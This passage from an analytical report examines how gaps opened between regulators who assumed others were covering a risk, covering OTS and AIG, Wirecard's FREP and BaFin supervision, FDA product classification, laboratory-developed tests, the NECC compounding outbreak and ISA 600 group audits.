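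But the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) could examine Financial Products, and did so several times from 2004. The rules about deferring to insurance regulators didn't prevent this, because the subsidiary wasn't an insurer. The agency's *Targeted Review* (2007) supports the rival explanation, that OTS looked and didn't understand what it saw.

Examiners carried out this review between April and July 2007, when the subprime market was already deteriorating. They rated the risk in the super senior swaps "low". The swaps covered a net $467.4 billion of debt, up from $360.9 billion a year earlier. AIG's main risk systems put the exposure at zero, on the grounds that the chance of a loss was "statistically infinitesimal". The examiners knew that these systems did not capture the product's risks, but they were satisfied with the subsidiary's supplementary model. The model used simulations with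 what the company considered worst-case data, and set each swap's threshold at a level that losses would stay below with 99.85 percent confidence.

The examiners noticed the subsidiary's exposure to subprime mortgages, which it estimated at $25.2 billion net, and warned that such debts might not perform as similarly rated ones had in the past. They then put off an in-depth review until 2008.

The model was used to assess whether defaults would ever be bad enough for AIG to have to pay, but AIG's immediate problem turned out to be finding cash for collateral. The review did not focus on treasury risk, which would normally include that problem, though OTS planned to cover some of the omitted subjects when it examined the parent company. Even a flawless model of defaults wouldn't have shown whether Financial Products could survive a downgrade. More enforcement power would have been of little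 use to OTS because it considered the risk low.

Finn gave a more flattering account, saying that after a review in early 2007 OTS recommended that AIG revisit its modelling assumptions because of the subprime market. The heavily redacted published version of the *Targeted Review* shows no such recommendation. The visible recommendations concern routine improvements in how the subsidiary measured and reported credit exposure. OTS may have given the advice in a redacted passage or a separate letter. Finn also pointed out that the rating agencies, AIG and its outside auditor had generally found the model's assumptions acceptable. Several parties therefore appeared to have checked the swaps, but all of them had accepted much the same assumptions.

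How OTS saw its job probably mattered as well. In June 2007, during this review, it took formal action against AIG's savings bank over mortgages that an affiliate had originated for the bank. It made AIG set aside $128 million, partly to reimburse borrowers who had paid excessive fees. So OTS could be forceful with AIG when the savings bank was involved. It did downgrade its rating of the whole group in March 2008, six months before the credit rating agencies acted. But Financial Products had decided in December 2005 to stop writing swaps on subprime debt, and by March 2008 the remaining task was to prepare for the consequences of the swaps it already had.

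### Who relied on whom at AIG

OTS's handling of the swaps does not qualify as assumed coverage under the three tests (power over the risk, doing less because of another body, and a false belief about that body). OTS had the power to examine the swaps, used it and came to the wrong conclusion. There is no sign that it thought another agency was watching Financial Products.

The European supervisors are a more likely case of one supervisor wrongly assuming that another covered a risk. OTS saw its main job as protecting a small savings bank, so any European supervisor that asked fewer questions about the group because OTS was "equivalent" would have been making that mistake. But a legal finding of equivalence doesn't prove that any of them did less, and Finn's testimony doesn't show what they believed.

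On OTS's side, the securities lending comes closest to a case of assumed coverage. The $90 billion programme was plainly a material risk to the holding company, so OTS could have asked the insurers about it directly, but its general practice was to rely on their regulators. Those regulators had approved the investment agreements, which gave OTS a finding of sorts to rely on, but approving an agreement isn't the same as watching what the managers buy with the cash. Each insurer also owned only a share of a common pool, and a regulator that looked at one share could easily have missed how fast the whole pool might run short. Assumed coverage is plausible here, but testing it would require evidence of what OTS believed the state regulators were doing, and Finn describes only the general policy.

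### What the United States changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS and moved supervision of savings and loan holding companies to the Federal Reserve. It also created a council of regulators that can place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision. The council placed AIG under that supervision in 2013 and released it in 2017. The act also gave two market regulators authority over most swaps.

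These changes addressed two of Finn's three recommendations, a supervisor for system-wide risk and regulation of credit default swaps. Congress didn't adopt the third, a federal supervisor for groups that consist mainly of insurers. Under the Act, the Federal Reserve must still rely as far as possible on other regulators' examination reports, so the same misunderstanding could happen again, though the Federal Reserve has a much wider view of its job than OTS had.

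### Wirecard and Germany's two tiers

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the index of the country's leading shares. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and within days it filed for insolvency. The money supposedly came from third-party acquiring, a business in which Wirecard referred customers to partner firms that processed their payments. In the first half of 2018 the partners now in question accounted for 51 percent of Wirecard's reported sales and a gross profit of about €250 million, roughly as much as the whole company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

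The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, investigated how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) describes a two-tier system. The first tier was the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that could examine a company only with its cooperation and needed its consent even to speak to its auditor. The second was BaFin, the federal financial regulator, which could compel a company and its auditor to hand over documents and could inspect premises.

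BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company. It could take over the examination only if the company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's results or how FREP had conducted the examination. BaFin couldn't give FREP instructions or set it a deadline, and no other authority supervised FREP.

FREP selected Wirecard through its ordinary sampling and rotation, examined the company's 2014 accounts between April 2015 and December 2016, and found no infringement. ESMA thought FREP should have paid more attention to the items that mattered most in Wirecard's business and been more sceptical when journalists and whistle-blowers made allegations during the examination.

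From 2016 to 2018, neither FREP nor BaFin started a new examination of Wirecard, so its accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017 went unexamined in those years. ESMA judged both bodies' resources adequate, so a lack of staff doesn't explain this. FREP missed warnings in the international press. BaFin could have requested an examination but didn't, and its accounting team was unaware of some of the relevant articles, including some that had caused the share price to fall sharply.

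These years are weaker evidence of assumed coverage than they appear. ESMA attributes the inaction to both bodies underestimating the allegations, and nothing suggests that FREP did not act because it thought BaFin was handling the matter. But the two-tier system did affect the blame, because ESMA graded BaFin more leniently than FREP for the same inaction on the grounds that BaFin had the smaller role in choosing which companies to examine. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts that a body that expects such leniency will feel less pressure to act.

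### Everyone waits for someone else

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported falsified and backdated contracts in Wirecard's Asian business. In February BaFin asked FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018, and FREP assigned essentially one examiner. The two bodies extended the examination to third-party acquiring only in October 2019, which ESMA considered too late because the press had raised serious doubts about that business early in the year.

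Also in October, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special investigation. KPMG reportedly had €10 million and up to 40 people, while FREP's budget for all special examinations was €400,000 in 2018. FREP decided to wait for KPMG's results, and BaFin considered that reasonable and left the examination with FREP. Public prosecutors had full forensic powers but depended on FREP and BaFin to report suspicions, and FREP reported a company only once it could say what the error in the accounts might be. BaFin notified the prosecutors on 18 June 2020, two days after Wirecard's auditor, EY, told BaFin about forged bank confirmations. Each of these decisions is defensible alone, but together they left the central question to a firm that Wirecard was paying.

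BaFin could intervene if it had substantial doubts about FREP. It interpreted this legal test strictly, as reserved for "exceptional cases" or "obvious and gross errors". It had found the test met several times with other companies, but always after FREP had finished. To do so during an examination, it would have had to know in some detail what FREP was doing, and FREP, citing confidentiality, gave only brief updates at quarterly meetings. BaFin first demanded a report on an unfinished examination after KPMG delivered its findings in late April 2020, fourteen months after BaFin had asked FREP to examine Wirecard.

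BaFin also could not check FREP's work afterwards if the company had accepted FREP's conclusion, because it then had no access to the file. This was an odd restriction, since a company that had deceived FREP would readily accept a clean result.

Confidentiality also restricted what BaFin could tell FREP. Because FREP was a private body, BaFin couldn't give it information from banking supervision or market-abuse investigations, and BaFin could pass on a whistle-blower's complaint only with that person's consent. In early 2019 an anonymous whistle-blower sent BaFin a preliminary report on Wirecard by the law firm Rajah & Tann. BaFin had no consent, so it didn't forward the report, and FREP eventually got it from Wirecard. ESMA reasonably questioned whether BaFin had needed to withhold a complaint whose author was anonymous.

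### How FREP and BaFin misread each other

FREP and BaFin discussed fraud at a working meeting on 1 October 2015 and thought they had agreed. FREP took the minutes to mean that German accounting supervision wasn't designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin took them to mean only that it wasn't designed to investigate them fully, and that FREP still had to examine accounts that might be fraudulent. ESMA found several disagreements of this kind.

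| Question | FREP's view | BaFin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Was suspected fraud FREP's job? | Fraud by top management was beyond its powers and resources | Yes; the legislature had created the system with such cases in mind |
| Could BaFin take over because it suspected fraud? | Yes; BaFin knew FREP's limits and could have had substantial doubts | No; an allegation of fraud gave it no legal grounds |
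| Did FREP have to report to BaFin during an examination? | Doubtful | Yes |
| What did BaFin's short-selling ban imply? | That BaFin had good reason to think the allegations unfounded | No such thing; FREP had misunderstood |

The ban in the last row dates from February 2019, when BaFin temporarily stopped investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. BaFin was also investigating possible market abuse. FREP didn't know BaFin's reasons for the ban, so it drew its own conclusion about Wirecard, which BaFin had just asked it to examine.

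The two bodies never discussed transferring the Wirecard examination to BaFin. FREP said this was because BaFin was well aware of FREP's powers. BaFin thought FREP remained responsible even if it found signs of fraud.

It is easy to show that supervisors held false beliefs here, and the ban is the best example in either case of one supervisor being reassured by another's action. But ESMA doesn't identify any step that FREP skipped because of the ban, so it is harder to show how much less FREP did.

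The test of power is the hardest to apply. FREP said dishonest managers would probably give it forged documents, which it couldn't check with third parties. BaFin said it couldn't demand account information from banks when supervising company accounts. ESMA concluded that both may have lacked the powers to substantiate a suspicion of crime, but acknowledged that wider powers might not have exposed the fraud earlier. Even if someone had told BaFin in 2019 that FREP didn't consider top-level fraud its job, BaFin would still have believed that it couldn't legally take over, so the gap might have remained. The examination of 2019 and 2020 is therefore a case of assumed coverage for accounting errors and lesser frauds, which both bodies could pursue, but only partly one for the fraud that happened.

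### Who supervised Wirecard for money laundering

BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary. It would also have been responsible for anti-money-laundering supervision of the parent company, Wirecard AG, if the parent had been a financial holding company. In 2017 BaFin and Germany's central bank decided that it wasn't one, based on the main business of the company and its subsidiaries.

The other possibility was a "financial enterprise", a category that state authorities supervise. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zur Einstufung der Wirecard AG als Technologieunternehmen und zur Verbindung zum Zahlungsdiensteaufsichtsgesetz* (2020), the federal government told opposition members of parliament that the district government of Lower Bavaria would have been responsible if it had classified Wirecard as a financial enterprise, and that only Lower Bavaria could make that decision.

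A log of contacts from the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, shows that an EY employee contacted Lower Bavaria on 20 February 2020 and argued that Wirecard did belong in this category. Five days later Lower Bavaria told BaFin that it agreed and asked for BaFin's final assessment. On 27 May BaFin replied that it couldn't rule on a state authority's responsibilities, according to an internal email to BaFin's president (Pötzsch 2020, *Wirecard AG/Zuständigkeit Bezirksregierung Niederbayern*). Lower Bavaria repeated that it considered itself responsible. On 25 June, a week after news broke that Wirecard's auditor would probably not approve its accounts, the Bavarian side changed its position.

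The Bavarian interior ministry gives a different account in *Wirecard (2)*, a set of questions from the state legislator Kaltenhauser (2021) with the ministry's replies. The ministry describes Lower Bavaria's original view as a first impression in an open-ended review, and says a closer look then showed that Wirecard wasn't a financial enterprise and that Lower Bavaria wasn't responsible. It also says the state government learned only on 23 June 2020 that BaFin didn't consider itself responsible. That may be compatible with Pötzsch's email, because an official could hear BaFin decline to rule on Lower Bavaria's role and still assume that BaFin itself was responsible.

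According to the official sources, no authority accepted responsibility for supervising the parent company. A second Deutscher Bundestag (2020) paper gives the federal government's view that the parent had no duties under the Money Laundering Act. Central Banking's *Bafin says it did not supervise scandal-hit Wirecard* reported that BaFin's head of press had already told a trade publication on 22 June that BaFin didn't supervise Wirecard and that he was "not aware" of any agency that did.

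If both governments read the law correctly, this was a case of missing authority, which fails the first test. If Lower Bavaria's original view was correct, it had been responsible but had not acted. Either way, between February and June 2020 each side had grounds to think the matter belonged to the other. BaFin had two messages from Lower Bavaria claiming responsibility, and Bavaria, by its own account, didn't know that BaFin had disclaimed responsibility. This resembles assumed coverage quite closely, but it began only four months before the company collapsed, so it can't explain the earlier years.

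### What Germany changed

Germany ended the two-tier system on 31 December 2021 and made BaFin the sole supervisor of company accounts. ESMA checked the results in its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024) and announced that Germany had expanded investigative powers and information exchange, and that BaFin now complied fully with the European guidelines on supervising accounts. Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* picks out two remaining criticisms: BaFin could be more clearly independent of the federal government, and its staff should face stricter rules on disclosing their share dealings.

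The reform removes the substantial-doubts hurdle and puts one body in charge, so BaFin no longer has a partner whose role it can misread. The wider powers matter at least as much, since BaFin doubted that its old powers would have let it investigate the fraud even if it had taken over. However, ESMA's reviews dealt with accounts, so they don't settle who should supervise a payments group's parent company for money laundering.

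Misunderstandings can also arise within a single agency, as the egg case showed at the Department of Agriculture. BaFin's rules already let its staff see other departments' files when they needed them. But when an anonymous complaint about Wirecard arrived on 8 June 2020, BaFin's market-abuse team did not pass it to the accounting team until 30 June, after Wirecard had filed for insolvency. BaFin attributed the delay to the complaint's length and complexity.

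## Dividing risks by product category: drugs, devices and laboratory tests

FREP and BaFin still disagreed about their duties when Wirecard collapsed. Regulators of medical products try to settle such questions in advance by classifying each product and assigning oversight according to its class. In the United States, much of this sorting happens inside the FDA, which has separate centres for drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. A blood-pressure pill goes to the drug centre and an artificial hip to the device centre, so it is clear which centre is responsible for each.

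The system comes under strain when a product fits two classes, or when a firm outgrows the class it started in.

### How FDA assigns a combination product

A drug-coated stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open and slowly releases a drug to stop tissue from growing back through the mesh. Because it combines a device with a drug, it is a *combination product*. American law requires FDA to put one centre in charge of reviewing it, chosen by the product's *primary mode of action*. FDA set up a procedure for this in 1991 but did not define "primary mode of action" until 2005. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, it means the mode of action that FDA expects to contribute most to the treatment as a whole.

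FDA staff therefore first identify what each part of the stent does. The mesh props the artery open, and the drug keeps it from narrowing again. Staff then decide which does more for the patient. FDA considers the mesh more important in coated stents because the drug helps to preserve what the mesh has achieved, so the device centre leads. The drug centre would lead on a disc that surgeons implant to release chemotherapy near a tumour, because the disc is mostly a way to deliver the drug.

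Some products work in two quite different ways, neither secondary to the other. RAPS's *Jurisdiction and Regulatory Pathway*, a handbook chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, warns that close cases may depend on subtle distinctions. If FDA can't identify a primary mode of action with reasonable certainty, it looks for a centre that already regulates combination products raising similar safety and effectiveness questions. If no centre does, the product goes to the one with the most expertise in the most significant of those questions.

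A company that dislikes the result can file a request for designation, which gets it a binding answer, or ask for informal feedback first. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on premarket review of combination products* notes that the Office of Combination Products makes the final decision. (Congress told FDA to create this office in 2002.)

The test is based on benefit, but the part of a product that contributes less benefit can still cause much of the harm. Some patients with early coated stents developed dangerous clots long after the operation, and doctors suspected the coating had slowed healing. A test based on risk might have given more weight to the drug.

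### What the device centre still has to ask

Engineers at the device centre can judge whether the mesh will fracture and whether a doctor can place it accurately. The drug centre's expertise is needed to judge whether the dose is safe, how quickly the drug leaves the coating, whether it survives months in a warehouse, and how it interacts with the other medicines that heart patients take. FDA's rules allow the lead centre to consult the other one, but putting the device centre in charge doesn't by itself answer the drug questions.

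The hardest questions concern the two parts together. A doctor expands the stent inside the artery with a balloon, which may crack the coating and change how much drug it releases. An engineer could see this as a dosage question and a pharmacologist could see it as a materials question, so each could leave it to the other. If the device centre asks only whether the drug is safe, the drug centre might correctly say yes, based on years of experience with the same drug as a pill. But that experience doesn't show whether the drug is safe when a stent presses it against the wall of an artery.

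A *hand-off*, a recorded transfer of a question together with its evidence, would help in both cases. The device centre would write down exactly what it wants to know and send the relevant test results, and the drug centre would state which questions it had answered. Any unanswered questions would then clearly remain the device centre's responsibility, because it has to decide on the whole product.

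### The European version

In the EU, this hand-off is between separate organisations. Public authorities such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) review medicines. Private organisations called *notified bodies*, designated under EU law to assess whether products meet legal requirements, review all but the simplest devices.

Article 117 of the Medical Device Regulation covers medicines that come with a built-in device, such as a pre-filled syringe. Under the older directives, the device part had to meet certain essential requirements, but the law didn't clearly require a notified body to confirm this. Citeline's *Why The New EU Medtech Regulations Have Caused Chaos And Concern* explains that the manufacturer must now submit a notified body's opinion on the device when applying to sell the medicine.

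EMA (2025) lists a certificate from a notified body and the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity as other ways to satisfy the article. A simple device that wouldn't need a notified body if sold by itself doesn't need a notified body's opinion here either. A declaration is only the manufacturer's own claim, so when a company relies on one, the medicines authority may be the first outside body to look at the device.

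For a drug-coated stent, the roles are reversed. The notified body leads and must consult a medicines authority about the drug. In both cases, EU law requires a document on the question for the other body, so a reviewer can easily see when it is missing from the file.

It is harder to tell when an opinion on a device is out of date. If a company reformulates its medicine and the liquid becomes thicker, a syringe that once worked well may be too stiff for patients with weak hands. Citeline's *EMA Answers More Questions For Manufacturers of Drug-Device Combos* reports that changes to the medicine might require a new or updated opinion on the device. But the people working on the medicine aren't necessarily well placed to notice that a change matters to the device. Danish industry groups still find the arrangement unclear. In Medicoindustrien's *Remove ambiguity and strengthen coordination for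 integral drug-device combination products (iDDCs)*, they ask for amendments to Article 117 as part of a proposed revision that would also change the list of product laws attached to the EU's AI Act.

### Genus v. FDA

A product with only one part can also fit two classes. Genus Medical Technologies makes Vanilla SilQ, a barium sulfate drink that helps doctors see a patient's digestive tract on X-rays. American law defines drugs and devices partly by the same intended uses, including diagnosis. The definition of a device excludes anything that achieves its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or by being metabolised. Barium sulfate works in neither way, so the drink seemed to satisfy both definitions.

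FDA said that it could choose in such cases, and it chose to treat the drink as a drug. Genus sued. Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021) reports the company's estimate that it would cost about $60,000 to clear the product as a device and $500,000 to get it approved as a drug.

In April 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for Genus, holding that FDA had no general discretion to classify a product as a drug when it met the narrower definition of a device. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal court limits FDA discretion in drug vs device classification*, the majority faulted the agency for making almost no factual findings about the product. Craven (2021), in *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices*, reported that by August FDA was preparing to reclassify some drugs as devices. Congress partly undid this in December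 2022 by declaring that contrast agents like Vanilla SilQ are drugs, regardless of the general definitions.

The ruling made the boundary depend more on how a product works and less on what FDA prefers. FDA would have reviewed the drink either way, so the ruling didn't expose a gap in oversight. But an eightfold difference in cost gives companies a strong reason to argue for the more lightly regulated class, and some may arrange their business to qualify for it.

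### Laboratory-developed tests

The boundary between FDA and other agencies has caused more trouble than the boundaries within FDA. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA’s Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court*, doctors send specimens to the laboratory, which generally doesn't sell the test. Many genetic tests work this way.

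Such a test can mislead patients even if the laboratory makes no mistakes. For a test that looks for a gene variant, *analytical validity* means that the laboratory detects the variant when it is present and not when it is absent. *Clinical validity* means that the variant tells you something about the patient's disease. A laboratory could detect a variant perfectly and still needlessly frighten thousands of people if the variant is harmless.

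The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies laboratories under a federal law known as CLIA. It checks matters such as staff qualifications, procedures and accuracy, but not clinical validity. FDA considers clinical validity when it reviews test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. FDA maintained that laboratory-developed tests were devices too, but for decades it exercised "enforcement discretion", choosing not to apply most device requirements to them. Two tests for the same mutation could therefore pose the same risk but get very different scrutiny, depending on whether the laboratory had bought the test or developed it.

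In May 2024 FDA issued a rule to end this policy. McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* (2025) describes a five-stage phase-out that was to begin in May 2025. Two trade and professional associations sued, one of them calling the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab". On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) notes that he cited a recent Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, under which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But Jordan found the statutes clear. In a passage quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*, he wrote that their text, structure and history "make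 clear that FDA lacks the authority" to regulate these tests.

The government decided not to appeal, according to Levenson (2025), who called this great news for clinical laboratories because the rule would have greatly increased their obligations. FDA removed the rule's text from its regulations in September 2025.

This gap doesn't count as assumed coverage, because neither agency mistakenly believed that the other was covering the risk. CMS knew that it wasn't checking clinical validity, and FDA knew that it wasn't either. Until 2025, FDA seemed to have the power to check it but to be choosing not to. If Jordan's ruling was right, FDA never had that power, and only Congress can grant it. The ruling didn't immediately change the laboratories' work, but it changed the remedy from persuading an agency to passing a law.

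New York State partly fills the gap by reviewing many of these tests before laboratories can offer them to its residents, and a good laboratory will look into clinical validity on its own initiative. Doctors are the people most likely to assume that somebody has checked. A doctor who sees a laboratory's federal certificate may think it means the test itself has been evaluated, much as Iowa's inspectors thought the presence of an egg grader meant someone had checked the henhouse.

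### The New England Compounding Center

*Compounding* means mixing or altering a medicine to suit a particular patient, for example by leaving out a dye that the patient is allergic to. The states license the pharmacists who do it. FDA regulates the companies that make drugs in bulk, and it must approve each new drug and enforces strict rules on manufacturing. Traditionally, a prescription for a named patient distinguished compounding from manufacturing.

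The New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Framingham, Massachusetts, had held a state pharmacy licence since 1998, which required an individual prescription for every dose it compounded. But it shipped large batches of drugs to hospitals and clinics around the country. In 2012 fungus contaminated three batches of an injectable pain steroid. NECC had sent 17,676 doses to customers in 23 states, and about 14,000 patients had received an injection before the recall, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak"* (2012). Many injections were into the area around the spinal cord, and some patients developed fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

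The Congressional Research Service's *Compounded Drugs* records that 20 states had reported 745 infections and 58 deaths by June 2013. BakerHostetler's *Note of Caution to Compounding Pharmacies* gives a later count of more than 100 deaths.

### What FDA and Massachusetts believed

FDA and the state's pharmacy board had known about problems at NECC for ten years before the 2012 meningitis outbreak. The fullest account is a staff report from the Senate's health committee (HELP), *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012). In 2002, several patients fell ill after injections of NECC steroids. Two of them, who had received the same drug that caused the later outbreak, went to hospital with meningitis-like symptoms. FDA and the board inspected the company together, and FDA found bacteria in 5 of 16 vials.

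On 5 February 2003, FDA and Massachusetts officials met to decide whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder, and settled on compounder. In its memo of the meeting, FDA warned of "serious public health consequences" if the company didn't improve, but said it generally deferred to the states on pharmacies. Five days later, FDA recommended in its inspection report that Massachusetts stop production until NECC could make its drugs reliably, and that FDA seek a court order itself if the state was unwilling to act.

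The state had the lead, FDA had a fallback, and both had seen the evidence, but the committee's staff found no sign that FDA checked whether the state's response was enough. The board inspected NECC again a year later and noted that the company had corrected the problems. In September 2004 the board voted for a public reprimand and three years of probation. NECC's lawyer objected that publicity would be "devastating", and in January 2006 the board accepted a much weaker, non-disciplinary agreement that required the company to hire an outside evaluator.

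That April, the evaluator, PSI, reported that NECC largely complied with pharmacy standards. Six days later, a jury convicted two PSI executives of fraud and other crimes. In *Testimony of Dr. Lauren Smith, Interim Commissioner*, Smith (2012) told the Senate on behalf of the Massachusetts health department that some of the board's staff learned of the convictions that month. She had found no evidence that they told the board, which went on to accept PSI's work. The board inspected pharmacies only after a complaint or a licence change, so it did not inspect NECC again until May 2011, when it found nothing wrong.

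In December 2006, FDA sent NECC a warning letter about selling drugs without prescriptions. FDA still did not know what, if anything, the board had done about the 2002 and 2003 inspections. In 2008 FDA wrote that it would check the company's practices in a future inspection, but it took no further action until the outbreak.

Unlike FREP and BaFin, FDA and the board agreed about who was responsible. Smith testified that Massachusetts law gave the board primary responsibility for overseeing pharmacies, and FDA held the same view, even when another state brought it evidence. In April 2011 Colorado ordered NECC to stop sending bulk drugs to Colorado hospitals and gave FDA a copy of the order, which FDA apparently didn't pass to Massachusetts. Colorado caught the company again in July 2012, and this time the complaint reached the board's executive director and lawyer. Neither acted on it, and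 about two weeks later NECC began producing the third contaminated batch.

FDA's conduct comes close to assumed coverage. It could have acted in 2003, and its own memo cites deference to the state as the reason it held back. But the documents show only that FDA officials didn't ask whether Massachusetts had solved the problem, not that they believed it had. Nothing in the Senate report or Smith's testimony suggests that the board was lenient with NECC because it expected FDA to step in. The board had examined at least twelve complaints about the company or its owner, and it failed mostly because its enforcement was weak.

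### Was FDA unable to act?

FDA offered a different explanation, that the law had limited what it could do. In 1997 Congress exempted compounded drugs from several requirements if pharmacies met certain conditions, including limits on advertising. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits as a violation of free speech. One federal appeals court held that the rest of the section was also invalid, another held that it remained in force, and the court covering Massachusetts didn't rule on the question. In *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, Hamburg (2013), then head of FDA, told Congress that it was unclear where in the country the section was in effect. Her colleague Janet Woodcock testified that the law didn't specify how many vials a pharmacist could make before being considered a manufacturer. FDA also worried that a crackdown would cut off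 drugs that hospitals needed.

Two courts considered this history because prosecutors had charged NECC managers with conspiring to defraud FDA. Stearns (2019), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions for Judgments of Acquittal*, threw out two convictions. In his view, FDA had not been regulating companies like NECC, which operated in a "regulatory lacuna" between pharmacy and factory, so the managers had no FDA function to obstruct. The appeals court reversed him. Barron (2021), in *United States v. Carter*, found no statement in which FDA had disclaimed its power to treat such a company as a manufacturer. A former FDA official had testified that the agency suspended all inspections of compounding pharmacies from 2009 to 2012, but Barron saw this as at most a policy decision that FDA could have reversed.

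Barron's reading seems better, although he assumed that the statute covered compounded drugs because the defendants hadn't properly raised the point at trial. Hamburg conceded that FDA could be more aggressive within its existing powers, and after the outbreak the agency inspected 55 pharmacies within months. Still, the legal doubts were real, and they weaken the case that FDA held back because it assumed Massachusetts was watching NECC. Even if someone had told FDA in 2010 that the state wasn't, the agency might well have stayed away for fear of losing another lawsuit.

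### A class that the company could fake

NECC also worked to remain classed as a pharmacy. Prosecutors showed that it filled orders for patients called "Wonder Woman" and "Filet O'Fish", and the indictment cited an email telling staff that names must resemble real ones. At other times it shipped the drugs first and attached a list of patients later. Its classification as a pharmacy rather than a manufacturer depended on paperwork that NECC itself produced, and the inspector who visited in May 2011 found no evidence that prescriptions were missing.

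A clear classification might not have prevented the outbreak, because classifying a company correctly achieves little if nobody acts on what inspectors find. The family that owned NECC also owned Ameridose, which compounded drugs in bulk for hospitals and had registered with the state board and, as a manufacturer, with FDA. FDA inspected Ameridose in 2008 and found it shipping products before sterility test results were in. Staff recommended a warning letter, but the agency never sent one. When inspectors returned after the NECC outbreak, they found many of the same faults as at NECC. FDA has not reported any contaminated drugs from Ameridose.

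### What changed after the outbreak

Hamburg asked Congress to leave oversight of traditional compounding with the states. Riskier work, such as making sterile drugs without prescriptions and shipping them to other states, would come under federal standards that FDA would enforce.

The Compounding Quality Act of November 2013 broadly followed this plan. It removed the unconstitutional advertising limits, so the rest of the 1997 section applies nationwide. It also created a class called *outsourcing facilities*, which can supply hospitals in bulk without prescriptions or getting each drug approved, but must register with FDA, follow its manufacturing rules and accept its inspections. The law also set up channels for FDA and the state boards to notify each other about problem pharmacies.

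Registration is voluntary, however. A pharmacy that doesn't register may fill only prescriptions for individual patients, and checking that it complies is mainly the states' job. But *State of Disarray*, a survey of pharmacy boards by the Office of Rep. Edward J. Markey, had concluded that most states weren't able to do this.

Massachusetts dealt with part of this problem within weeks of the outbreak. Pharmacies that make sterile drugs must now report how much they produce and where they send it, which should alert the board to any that are operating like manufacturers. All licensed pharmacies must also tell the board when another state or the federal government is investigating them. Under that rule, NECC would have had to report Colorado's investigation itself, and it might not have done so, given that it invented patients. Production volume is harder to hide because hospitals and shipping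 firms also keep records.

### What a class settles

Classification works best when it depends on a fact that regulators can establish once. A stent's mesh will still be holding the artery open ten years after approval, so the device centre will still be the right one to lead. NECC's class depended on what it did with every order, so it could change class without telling anyone. Regulators need to recheck the class of a firm like that regularly. Neither FDA nor Massachusetts had clearly taken on that task, and until 2012 the board didn't collect the production figures needed to do it.

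The other regulators can also tell from a product's class whom to ask, but they still have to ask. When FDA wrote its warning letter in December 2006, a call to Boston could have revealed that the board had closed its case in June, relying on an evaluator whose executives had just been convicted of crimes connected with defrauding FDA.

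## Several auditors for one company

Three of the best-known corporate frauds of the past forty years happened at companies with more than one auditor, even though auditors should find it easier to divide a job than FDA and Massachusetts did. Auditors belong to one profession, follow shared standards, and have contracts that specify what each of them will examine.

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. If the company is a group with subsidiaries in dozens of countries, one firm rarely examines them all. The *lead auditor* (or group auditor) decides which subsidiaries need audit work, and other firms do some of that work and report back. The lead auditor also checks how the company combined the subsidiaries' accounts, for example whether it cancelled out the money they owe one another. The lead auditor then signs one opinion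 on the whole group, and that opinion may rest largely on other firms' work.

### Who answers for the other firm's work

*International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), usually called ISA 600, makes the partner in charge of a group audit "ultimately responsible" for all of it. The standard comes from the IAASB, an international board that writes auditing standards, and covers financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023. It treats the firms that examine subsidiaries, the *component auditors*, as members of the lead partner's team.

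The lead auditor must tell the component auditors about any *related parties* that matter to their work, meaning people or companies whose ties to the group might let them deal with it on unusual terms. The component auditors must report back on suspected fraud, weak controls, errors above a set size and their overall findings. Where the risk of a serious error is higher and a component auditor is choosing the tests, the lead auditor must evaluate whether those tests are appropriate. If the lead auditor has serious concerns about a component auditor's competence, it must get the evidence without that firm.

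The lead auditor also limits the size of error that each component auditor may let through. Suppose an error of more than €10 million would mislead investors in the group. If three component auditors all worked to that limit, each could miss a €6 million error and still have done its job, but the group's accounts might be wrong by €18 million. ISA 600 therefore requires a lower limit for each component than for the group.

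The lead auditor can't mention the component auditors in the published opinion unless the law requires it. If it does, the lead auditor must also state that this doesn't reduce their own responsibility.

In its comments on the draft, PwC, one of the largest audit networks, objected that this concentration of duty put "excessive sole responsibility" on the lead partner and took too much away from component auditors. If component auditors feel less responsible, they may check less carefully, and the lead partner may not notice. The new rules also take time to change what auditors do. In ICAEW's *Group auditing nine key changes for auditors*, a British training director said guidance on the UK version seemed slow to reach front-line staff.

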